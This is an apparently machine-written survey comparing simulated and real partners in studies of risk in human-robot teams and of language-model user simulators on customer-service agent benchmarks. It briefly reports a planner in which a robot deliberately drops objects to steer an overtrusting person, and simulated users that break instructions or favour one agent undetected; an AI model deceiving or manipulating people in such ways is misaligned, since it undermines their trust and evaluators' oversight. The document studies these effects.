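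Trust may depend on the cause too. A person who expects a large penalty and sees the robot walk towards it may conclude that the robot is incompetent or badly informed. If they agreed with the robot about the odds, they might only think it was bolder than they were. Explaining the real odds could restore trust in the first case but wouldn't help in the second. Smith and Zhang plan to have robots explain why bad outcomes occurred. Testing this on people with induced beliefs would make the explanations look more effective than they are for people with a settled dislike of risk.

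Researchers could instead ask people how much risk they usually accept and group them by their answers, but those answers may not match how people behave. In UC San Diego's *How risk averse are humans when interacting with robots*, people answered a survey about being near shoppers with COVID-19, then chose between three routes to the milk aisle, with a reward for getting there quickly. Their survey answers consistently understated the risks they were willing to take. Grouping them by survey would have put some people who took the short, crowded route in the cautious group.

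Researchers can also use real stakes. Bridgwater created risk in a virtual nuclear site by tying participants' pay to performance. Pay gives people a reason to care about a penalty, but it doesn't give the researcher equal numbers of cautious and bold participants. Smith and Zhang's method does, although it leaves open whether they changed anyone's attitude to risk.

### The people who did not comply

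The summary's wording suggests that the eight excluded people were in addition to the 38. If so, the researchers excluded 17% of participants. They had a good reason, since they needed to know which robot matched each person, and the labels "right" and "wrong" may be reversed for someone who ignored the description.

However, the exclusions change what the result measures. Suppose that the matching robot earns 10 points more than the other one with the 38 people who complied, and 10 points less with the eight who did the opposite of what the description was meant to produce. The average benefit is 10 points for those who complied, but 6.5 for all 46 people. If the robots do equally well with the eight, the average for all 46 is 8.3. A developer who releases a robot can't exclude customers who don't fit its categories, so the smaller figures are closer to what that developer would see.

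A simulated partner always complies, because its parameters determine what it does. The researchers removed people who didn't comply, which made the human sample more like the simulated one and agreement between the two more likely. This matters most for predictability, because if the remaining people are those whose choices fit one of the two models, it is less surprising that that model predicts them better.

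If the researchers judged compliance from the games with the robot, the robot could have affected who was excluded. A person who has heard about large penalties may start to follow a robot that keeps taking the risky route, because splitting up is worse. They would then look like someone who had ignored the description. Excluding such people would remove those who had adapted best to a misaligned partner, and the harm from misalignment would look greater than it was. Judging compliance in a separate task before the first game would avoid this.

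### Agreement in direction and agreement in size

A wrong model lowered the reward in both settings, so the direction of the effect transferred. The size may not have.

A sample of 38 gives only a rough estimate of an effect's size. In a comparison between two groups of 19, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 0.65 standard deviations, so a measured difference of 0.9 could reflect a true difference anywhere from 0.25 to 1.55. The margin would be narrower if each person had played with both robots. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, because a modest effect has to be overestimated to pass the test.

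*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models how people's trust changes as a robot succeeds and fails. The simulated influences on trust ranked in much the same order as those found in people, but their sizes matched in only four of eight categories.

Size matters here because a robot doesn't have to guess at all. It can assume that its partner is rational, which is the usual default. Call the benefit of a right guess over this default $G$ and the cost of a wrong guess $L$. If the robot guesses correctly with probability $q$, guessing pays only when

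$$q > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

Suppose that in simulation a right guess gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 4. Guessing then raises the average score if the robot is right more than half the time. If a right guess gains only 1 point with people and a wrong one still loses 4, the robot has to be right more than 80% of the time. A robot that is right 70% of the time would gain an average of 1.6 points a game in simulation but lose half a point with people, even though right guesses help and wrong guesses hurt in both settings.

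The two-by-two design compares a right guess with a wrong one, so it measures $G + L$. If that sum is 5 points, the robot might need to be right 80% of the time or only 20%, depending on how the 5 points divide between $G$ and $L$. Measuring that split would require a third robot that assumes a rational partner.

Smith and Zhang argue from their results that a robot should plan for the possibility that its model of the person is wrong, because a wrong model damages both performance and trust. This argument depends only on the direction of the effect, which is the finding their experiment with people best supports.

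### A robot that works out its partner's attitude

In a second 2025 paper, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang have the robot work out its partner's attitude to risk during play and adapt to it, instead of starting with one fixed assumption. They compare it with an agent that assumes a rational partner, the baseline missing from the two-by-two design. In tests where all the partners were programs, the adaptive agent did significantly better on team performance, smoothness of coordination, respect for the partner's risk preferences and predictability.

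The code for the paper, released as *risky overcooked* (Smith and Zhang, 2025), includes a test in which the agent infers whether a simulated partner is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The agent uses Bayesian inference to update the probability of each type after every move, as the table-carrying robot did to infer adaptability.

The invented route game shows how this works and where it is slow. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three types of partner and applies the noisily rational formula, with $\beta = 1$, to each type's values for the two routes. A risk-averse partner would take the short route 5% of the time, a neutral one 73% and a risk-seeking one 82%. The table shows the agent's updated probabilities after the partner takes the short route.

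| Times the partner took the short route | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 64% |

After one move, the robot can almost rule out a risk-averse partner, but even after five it can barely tell the other two types apart, because both usually make the same choice. This confusion is harmless in this game because the robot should take the short route with either type. It would matter if the two types differed on the next choice.

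Smith and Zhang write that their results suggest the method will also work with real partners who have these biases. Their experiment with people found that the robot's model of risk makes a difference to human teams, which gives some support to the premise behind this claim. But the robots in that experiment never had to work out anyone's attitude to risk, so it doesn't show that the method would work with real people. The experiment also didn't compare a risk-sensitive robot with one that assumes a rational partner.

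It is also easier for the agent to infer a partner's attitude to risk when the partner is simulated and chooses by cumulative prospect theory. The agent's model describes such partners, so enough evidence should bring its estimate close to the truth. But a person may take the short, risky route because they are in a hurry or haven't noticed the other one. The agent's model doesn't include these reasons, so the agent will still become more confident that the person likes risk.

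An AI partner can also misjudge people who give way to it. Suppose the robot visibly sets off along the short route before the person has chosen. A risk-averse person values the short route at 2.5 points and splitting up at 0, so by the same formula they would follow 92% of the time. A risk-seeking person would nearly always follow. Following therefore reveals almost nothing about the person's attitude to risk, and a robot that allows for its own influence, as level-k reasoning can, will learn little from it. Otherwise, the robot will take the move as evidence that the person likes risk, choose the short route again, and see the person follow again.

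## Other studies of risk with simulated and real partners

Few researchers besides Smith and Zhang have run the same risky task with simulated partners and then with real people. Most have either tested a model of risky choice on people without first simulating the team, or simulated risk-sensitive people without testing real people. The closest parallel is a series of experiments led from the University of Michigan, in which a robot advises a person searching a town for gunmen.

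### Advice in a search for threats

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of this search and a study with people. At each site, a drone estimates the chance that a gunman is inside. The robot then recommends either going straight in, which is quick but risks injury, or sending an armoured robot first, which is safe but slow, and the person decides which to do.

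In the simulation, an injury deducts $10w$ points and the delay deducts $10(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight a person gives to health rather than time. A cautious person has a higher $w$ than a bold one. The robot has its own $w$, which may differ from the person's.

The simulated person trusts the robot more after good advice and less after bad advice. After $n_s$ good recommendations and $n_f$ bad ones, average trust is

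$$\frac{\alpha_0 + v^s n_s}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + v^s n_s + v^f n_f}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ set the initial trust, and $v^s$ and $v^f$ set how much each success and failure counts. The researchers took these values from people in an earlier experiment. Advice is good if it turned out at least as well for the person as the alternative would have. The person accepts a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise makes a noisily rational choice.

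Bhat and colleagues simulated two towns, one with gunmen at 30% of sites and the other with gunmen at 70%. Trust at the end of the mission fell into four regions, depending on how the person and the robot each weighed health against time. Trust was generally high when their weights roughly matched. It could become very low when a cautious person had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, but mainly in the more dangerous town. In the safer town, a mismatched robot could still keep the person's trust.

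Much of this follows from the definition of good advice. A robot that weighs health and time equally always recommends going in, because waiting always loses 5 points and going in loses 5 points only if there is a gunman. A person with a health weight of 0.7 loses 7 points from an injury and 3 from the delay, so that advice is bad at every site with a gunman, and the amount of bad advice rises with the number of gunmen.

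When the robot and the person are both extremely cautious, the robot always recommends protection. Oddly, under the same definition, the person still counts this as bad advice whenever the site turns out to be empty. The table shows how often such a person would judge the advice good.

| Robot's advice | Gunmen at 30% of sites | Gunmen at 70% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Always go straight in | 70% | 30% |
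| Always use protection | 30% | 70% |

If successes and failures count equally, trust moves towards these percentages. In the safer town, the person would end up trusting the reckless robot more than the one that shares their priorities. Bhat and colleagues also found low trust between two extremely cautious partners, and concluded that matching a person's values completely may not always be best. But real people may not judge advice only by its outcome. Someone who walks unprotected into a house on a robot's advice may resent the advice even if the house is empty.

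In the study with people, 24 students each completed three 40-site missions, each with a different robot. One robot assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another learned the student's priorities from their choices, but used them only to predict the student's trust and behaviour. The third did the same, but also based its advice on those priorities.

| Measure | Assumes shared priorities | Learns but does not adapt | Learns and adapts |
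|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (differences not significant) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

As the simulation had predicted, in a dangerous town an adaptive robot kept the trust of people who care about health and a fixed robot lost it. But every mission had gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites, so the study couldn't test the simulation's most distinctive prediction, that a mismatch does little harm when danger is low. The study also provides little evidence about bold people with a cautious robot, because the researchers expect most people to favour health in this task.

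Simulated people follow more advice as their trust grows, but the students seem to have made much the same choices with all three robots, relying on the drone's estimates. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students trusted the adaptive robot more because its advice matched what they were going to do anyway. This would also explain why the extra trust did not significantly improve performance.

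### When the robot starts with a good guess

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments, the second with the same 24 students. In the first, 30 other students worked with robots that began with an estimate of people's priorities calculated from earlier participants. Average trust in the three robots was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72, so adapting made no difference to trust.

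This agrees with the simulation, in which any robot with roughly the right weights keeps people's trust. It also suggests that the large benefit in the other experiment came from correcting a poor first guess. A developer who has records from similar people may not need a robot that adapts to each of them. (All 54 participants were students at one university, which probably made a good guess easier.)

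The students in the first experiment were also less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future (3.7 out of 7) than on the one that never learned (4.3). Bhat and Shi suggest that even slight adaptation made the robot harder to predict. The simulated person's trust does not depend on predictability, so the simulation could not have produced this result. However, this was the only significant difference among seven measures. If the measures were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 30% chance of at least one significant difference.

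In an earlier paper, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) reported results for the same three robots with 12 students. The adaptive robot again earned the most trust. The researchers were still collecting data, so these students may be among the 24 in the later study, and the result may not be a separate confirmation.

### Models of risky choice

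Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared how well cumulative prospect theory and the noisily rational formula describe real people's choices. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they stopped, they would have to pay a late fee, but if they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket.

The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%, and most people chose to stop in both cases, even though accelerating was better on average at 5%. These people were not simply careless, because they took the better option 93% of the time when it was much better than the other.

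Both models fitted the choices equally well at 95%, but prospect theory fitted far better at 5%, where the noisily rational formula could get no closer than an even split. Kwon and colleagues' version of prospect theory has six adjustable numbers, including the noise, while each condition yields only one number to explain, the share of people who stopped. With so many adjustable numbers, the model can match almost any share, and it also fitted a set of reckless drivers whom the researchers had invented. The survey is therefore better evidence against the noisily rational formula than for prospect theory. Fitting the model to one level of risk and predicting the other would have been a stronger test.

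Kwon and colleagues then had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time. The Stanford AI Lab reports that in preliminary studies people chose the stable tower 84% of the time, although it earned one point less on average.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates don't predict this choice. Under those estimates, the stable tower has a value of 14.0. The unstable tower has a value of 15.7, because the 105 points have a value of 60.1 and the 20% chance is weighted as 26%. A robot using those estimates would have predicted the wrong tower. Kwon and colleagues' model predicted the right one because they had fitted it to choices between these towers.

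Ten people then built towers in the laboratory. After ten practice towers, they built one with a robot that used prospect theory and one with a robot that used the noisily rational formula. They built the stable tower 75% of the time, so the preference found in the survey also held in the physical task. The noisily rational robot predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. Teams finished significantly faster with the prospect-theory robot, which also travelled a shorter distance. This shows that predicting the person correctly is useful, but a robot that only counted which tower people usually built would have made the same prediction.

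Ferreira and colleagues used prospect theory to study coordination, but they tested no people. Their agents are two hunters who each choose between a stag and a hare. Each earns 5 points if both hunt the stag, a hunter who tries for the stag alone loses 1, and a hare is always worth 1. A hunter with no biases should hunt the stag if the partner has more than a one-third chance of doing so.

Ferreira and colleagues report that loss aversion can increase stag hunting, but this result applies to the point where both hunters are indifferent between the two animals. If a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain, the stag becomes less attractive, and a hunter needs to be 45% sure that the partner will also hunt it. The calculated rate of stag hunting then rises, because each hunter stays indifferent only if the other chooses the stag more often. This doesn't mean that two wary strangers would be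 more likely to start hunting stags.

Ferreira and colleagues also simulated hunters moving around a canyon. Hunters that distorted probabilities learned to meet at the stag, while hunters that maximised the average outcome did not. In the main version, the distortion makes an 80% chance count as 88%, whereas the 1992 estimates reduce it to 61%. Coordination became difficult when each extra point was given slightly less value, with an exponent of 0.95 instead of 1, and the 1992 estimate of that exponent is lower still, at 0.88. The agents that coordinated well were therefore less like typical people in these respects, which weakens the paper's suggestion that people coordinate well because of their biases. The paper proposes behavioural experiments as future work.

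### From online videos to a robot in the room

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that accounts for a person's trust. In the task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. The person can let the robot pick up each object or step in and do it themselves. The team earns 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but loses 9 if the robot breaks the glass. If the person steps in, the team earns nothing.

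The researchers first learned from 222 people online how trust changes and when people step in. These people watched videos of the robot and decided before each attempt whether to intervene. According to the planner, the robot should start with the bottles, which people let it handle even when they don't trust it, and leave the glass until last. A simpler robot that ignored trust started with the glass.

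Chen and colleagues compared the two robots with 201 people online, who again watched videos, and then with 20 people who sat across from a physical robot. Both groups were real people, so comparing them can show whether online results hold in person, but not whether results with artificial partners hold for real people. The planner did use a model of a person to choose its actions, but the researchers had built that model from human answers in the same task.

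The team's reward was significantly higher with the trust-based planner, both online and in person. With that planner, people stepped in for the glass 31% less often online than they did with the simpler robot, and 71% less often in person. The in-person figure is imprecise because only ten people worked with each robot.

It is less certain that the planner succeeded by raising trust. Average trust developed in much the same way with both robots, possibly because an early success with the glass impresses people more than a late one. A model in which trust affects people's choices fit the original data only slightly better than a model without trust, and its extra parameters could account for the improvement. The planner's order may work simply because people have watched the robot succeed several times before it reaches for the glass.

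The robot never dropped anything in these tests. Chen and colleagues used only simulation to study what the robot should do if it breaks the glass 90% of the time. In one case, the best plan was for the robot to drop the bottles on purpose, so that a person who trusted it too much would take the glass themselves.

In this case, the researchers reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points, so dropping three bottles gives up 0.9 points. Letting the robot try the glass loses 7.8 points on average. Dropping the bottles therefore raises the expected score if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. But in the model, people never suspect the robot of failing deliberately. A person who noticed might stop cooperating altogether, and the simulation cannot represent this.

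### Risk-taking that depends on the partner

Simulated partners usually have a fixed attitude to risk, but people become more or less willing to take risks depending on what they know about their partner and what it does. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an AI agent. Each team earned points for identifying targets, which was safe, and for identifying enemy weapons, which meant flying within their range. One group first read six pages about the agent, another practised with it, and a third did neither.

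People who had read about the agent tended to give it all the dangerous work and keep their own aircraft safe, which usually earned about 1,300 points. The team could score higher only by finishing early, and that required the person to take some of the risk.

The groups' average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest. A study that recorded only average scores would have found that reading made no difference. The readers' scores also varied less, although that could be due to chance.

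The readers avoided danger themselves but accepted it for their partner, so a single number for each person's attitude to risk can't describe them. Their attitude may not have changed, because they had read in the document that the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, which made it sensible to give the agent the dangerous work. A simulated person would need to respond to this kind of information as well as have a preference about risk.

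In *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio (2026) studied people playing with a small humanoid robot. They adapted a common test in which each pump of a balloon adds to the player's winnings, but the player loses them if the balloon bursts. People took more risks when they played with or against the robot than when they played alone. Competition led to fewer bursts and higher scores, while collaboration raised risk without similar gains. If this holds in other tasks, a simulated teammate will be too cautious if its attitude to risk is based on people who were tested alone.

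What a robot says may also affect how much risk people take, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues gave the balloon test to people who were alone, with a silent robot, or with a robot that encouraged them to take risks. The encouraged group took more risks and earned more money, while the silent robot had no significant effect. People in the other two groups became more careful after a balloon burst, but the encouraged group did not. *Robots to the rescue* (2025) found that encouragement had no significant effect, but a robot discouraging risk reduced it.

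People may also copy a partner that doesn't speak to them. Science of Intelligence's *Are we taking riskier decisions in the presence of others?* describes an experiment in which people played 160 rounds of a balloon-inflating game alongside virtual agents, with no communication. The players took more risks when the agents inflated their balloons for longer.

If a bold robot makes a cautious person bolder, the mismatch between them will shrink as they play, and a simulation with fixed attitudes to risk would overstate the lasting harm. In Smith and Zhang's study, people's trust in the mismatched robot fell over time, so any such change was too small to prevent the decline.

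### Simulated risk-takers in 2026

Researchers still publish studies of risk that use only simulated people. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that learns how to move through crowds from people's choices between possible actions. Simulated users made these choices, some according to prospect theory and others based on average outcomes.

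A robot that assumes people judge risks by their average outcome can misinterpret someone who worries about rare accidents. By the 1992 estimates, people treat a 1% chance of a loss as about 4%. The robot would attribute the person's caution to a collision being four times as bad as it is. It would then be far too cautious in a crowd where the chance of a collision is 50%, because the person treats that chance as only about 45%.

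Tung and colleagues found that a robot that learned with prospect theory chose better actions for simulated users who followed that theory, while a robot that assumed users judge by averages did better with users who did. The experiment shows that a robot chooses worse actions when it assumes the wrong kind of user. It doesn't show which kind real people are, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work.

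In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated people as prospect-theory agents in games against AI agents that maximise the average outcome. They describe the work as an early framework for comparing human and AI preferences, and do not present it as a prediction of how people will behave.

### Points and imagined penalties

Even in the studies with people, the risks were mostly unreal. In Bhat and colleagues' study, students could lose only a virtual soldier's health. In Kwon and colleagues' study, drivers imagined the $500 ticket. Chen and colleagues paid every participant a flat $1 online or $10 in person, so a broken glass would not have reduced anyone's pay.

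When the stakes aren't real, people can seem more cautious or bolder than they are. Someone who says they would stop at a yellow light doesn't actually risk returning a car late. In UC San Diego's virtual grocery store, people chose the certain reward instead of weighing the risk of catching COVID-19. They may have been discounting the risk, but they also knew they couldn't catch the virus from simulated shoppers.

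Small stakes also make choices look more random. Under the noisily rational formula with $\beta = 1$, a person picks the better option 99% of the time if it is worth 5 points more, but 52% if it is worth 0.1 points more. A person who hardly cares about the points will therefore seem to have no consistent attitude to risk. Simulated partners avoid this problem because the researcher sets how much each point matters to them.

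Prospect theory in its usual form does not adjust for the size of the stakes. Multiplying every amount by 100 multiplies every value by a common factor, so the model ranks the options in the same order. It predicts that someone who prefers a certain $1 to an 80% chance of $1.30 will also prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130. If people become more cautious as the amounts grow, a robot that uses this model to learn their preferences from small prizes will overestimate how much risk they will take with large ones.

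Paying for performance gives participants a reason to care about points, but the payment rule can also change how much risk they should take. Bowers and colleagues gave a 25% bonus to the top fifth of participants. The safe strategy earned about 1,300 points, close to the average, so it was unlikely to win the bonus. A player who cared only about the money had a reason to gamble, even if gambling lowered their expected score.

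These problems affect estimates of how cautious people are more than they affect comparisons between two robots in the same game, where the stakes are equal. Bhat and colleagues' finding that people trusted the adaptive robot more is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much people care about health. But the size of the difference could change outside the game. In the simulation, trust falls a little with each piece of bad advice, and in the experiment, meeting a gunman without protection took away five health points. A real soldier might stop listening to the robot after one such meeting.

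## Whether language models can stand in for users

The simulated people in most studies of risk follow formulas and can't hold a conversation, so developers of assistants and customer-service agents often use a language model to play the user. In comparisons with real users, these simulated users tended to make customer-service agents look better than they are, though not on every task or for every group.

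### From an instruction to a score

In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer, using an instruction that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for a 1000 ml one that they also ordered recently, but will accept a different material if that exact bottle is no longer available. After each of the agent's replies, the model reads the instruction and the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message, until it ends the conversation.

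The instruction says what the customer wants but not how they go about getting it. One customer may mention the other materials straight away, and another may forget them unless the agent asks. An agent that never asks about alternatives can succeed with the first customer and fail with the second. The benchmark score therefore depends on both the agent $A$ and the user $U$:

$$S(A, U) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(A, U)$$

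where $r_i$ is 1 if the pair solves task $i$ and 0 if not.

The simulated user can also break its instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, checked for this in tau-bench tasks and found it in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations. Tau-bench still counts these conversations as successes for the agent.

### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks as 451 people to see how far the two differ, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The people lived in the United States and played the customer from the same written instructions. Three separate groups of people each covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

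They measured behaviour in four areas. The table gives examples from each.

| Area | What the researchers counted | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
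| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier identified themselves with just a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent had the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, which the agent had just said was for a different trip.

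To turn such counts into scores, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulated user's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

Identical values score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 and its share of short messages scores 7. Each area's score is the average over its counts. These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and patterns. For example, the reaction-to-errors score covers all of the user's messages, not just those that follow an error by the agent.

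A fifth measure, the calibration error, asks whether the agent succeeds on the same kinds of task with simulated users as with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{people}}(b)\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, and the two $p$ terms are the agent's success rates at that level. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks and three levels.

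| Difficulty | Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 10% | 30% | 0.08 |
| Moderate | 40 | 70% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Easy | 20 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The agent succeeds on half of the tasks overall with both real and simulated users. The calibration error is still 0.16, because its success rate with simulated users is 20 points too low on hard tasks and 20 points too high on moderate ones.

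The sixth measure is how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues convert the calibration error so that higher is better, then average all six measures into an index from 0 to 100.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
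| DeepSeek-V3.1 (best) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion (worst) | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index values, yet its calibration error is no larger than the error between groups of people. A simulated user can therefore write very differently from a customer and still lead to similar results. For a developer who only wants to know the agent's success rate, the calibration error may be more useful than the index, because half of the index comes from style, information and clarification.

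The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the user, reaching 77.8% with one of them, the highest rate. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

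Simulated users may inflate an agent's success rate by more than the comparison shows, because the researchers first used GPT-5 to remove people who had played their part badly or answered the survey carelessly. A company's figures include confused and inattentive customers, who probably lower the success rate.

GPT-5.1's ratings were inflated too. It rated the same conversations that people had taken part in, so easier conversations can't explain its higher ratings. It overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

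The benchmark's pass/fail scoring did not match people's judgments either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. Even if a simulated user reproduced the human success rate exactly, that rate would rest on a measure that people often disagree with.

### Faults that the index doesn't detect

A good measure of realism should give a lower score to a simulated user with a serious fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by deliberately adding ten faults to a simulated user run on GPT-5.6 Terra. For instance, they changed its goal, told it to approve broken work, or told it to favour one agent. An adapted version of the behavioural part of the index above detected none of the faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six each, but none detected the favouritism,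 which directly changes the ranking of agents.

The index compares averages over many conversations, so it can't show whether each user kept to their own goal. The test may also have been unfavorable to the index, because the tasks involved creating websites, documents and other files rather than customer service.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults, but they chose the faults themselves. One fault also raised some of the simulated user's realism scores. The normal simulated user sent more messages than real people do, and forcing it to stop too early brought its conversations closer to the human length.

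The researchers also compared six simulated users with 351 real sessions. One simulated user came closest to the human reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like people. Developers may therefore want one simulated user for ranking agents and another for realistic conversations. The human reference ranking was indirect, because a language model derived it from how real users reacted in their messages.

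### Results by simulator, difficulty and dialect

The other large comparison on tau-bench is *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues. They first ran all the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
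| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The range is 9 percentage points. A developer who tested two agents, each with a different simulated customer, could mistake a gap that large for progress.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved in three of the five.

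Part of the first difference comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 10% will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so some "0%" tasks were bound to look easier on a second test. Task selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since an agent with a true rate of 30% would fail all five runs only 17% of the time, and it doesn't explain the drop on the moderate tasks. However, with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could account for much of either result.

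The simulation was also a better guide for some people than for others. Its average success rate on the 18 tasks was 50.0%.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
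| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average almost equals the result for speakers of Standard American English but is more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for Standard American English and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

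The simulation also misrepresented why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but 24% of the failures with people. With people, the user was usually the cause, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer working from the simulated failures might keep correcting the agent's actions when the agent needed to get better at handling confused customers.

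### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that agents succeed more often on average with simulated customers than with real people. The difference was up to 14 percentage points in Zhou and colleagues' study, and about 5 points when Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with American participants. Both also found that simulated customers are too polite. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39% of the simulated customer's messages and 20% of people's.

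The two studies don't show that the error goes in the same direction on every task. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard. Zhou and colleagues' calibration error can't be used to check this, because it ignores whether each difference is positive or negative. The studies also used different agents and defined difficulty differently. A developer can expect the overall score to be too high, but can't correct it by subtracting the same amount from every task's score.

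Neither study had people use more than one agent, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulated users from most to least human-like stayed largely the same. However, the human results still came from conversations with GPT-5.2.

Both teams tried to fix the problem with better prompts. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a local name and city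 reduced the error for India but increased it for Kenya.

### Studies in which simulation came closer

Simulated users did better where the person's role was narrow. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduced PeopleJoin, a benchmark in which an agent answers a question by messaging simulated colleagues who each hold some of the documents. The researchers repeated 100 tasks with a person replacing one of the colleagues.

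| Measure | With one person | Fully simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score (0 to 100) | 50 | 44 |
| Messages per task | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Words per task | 198 | 187 |

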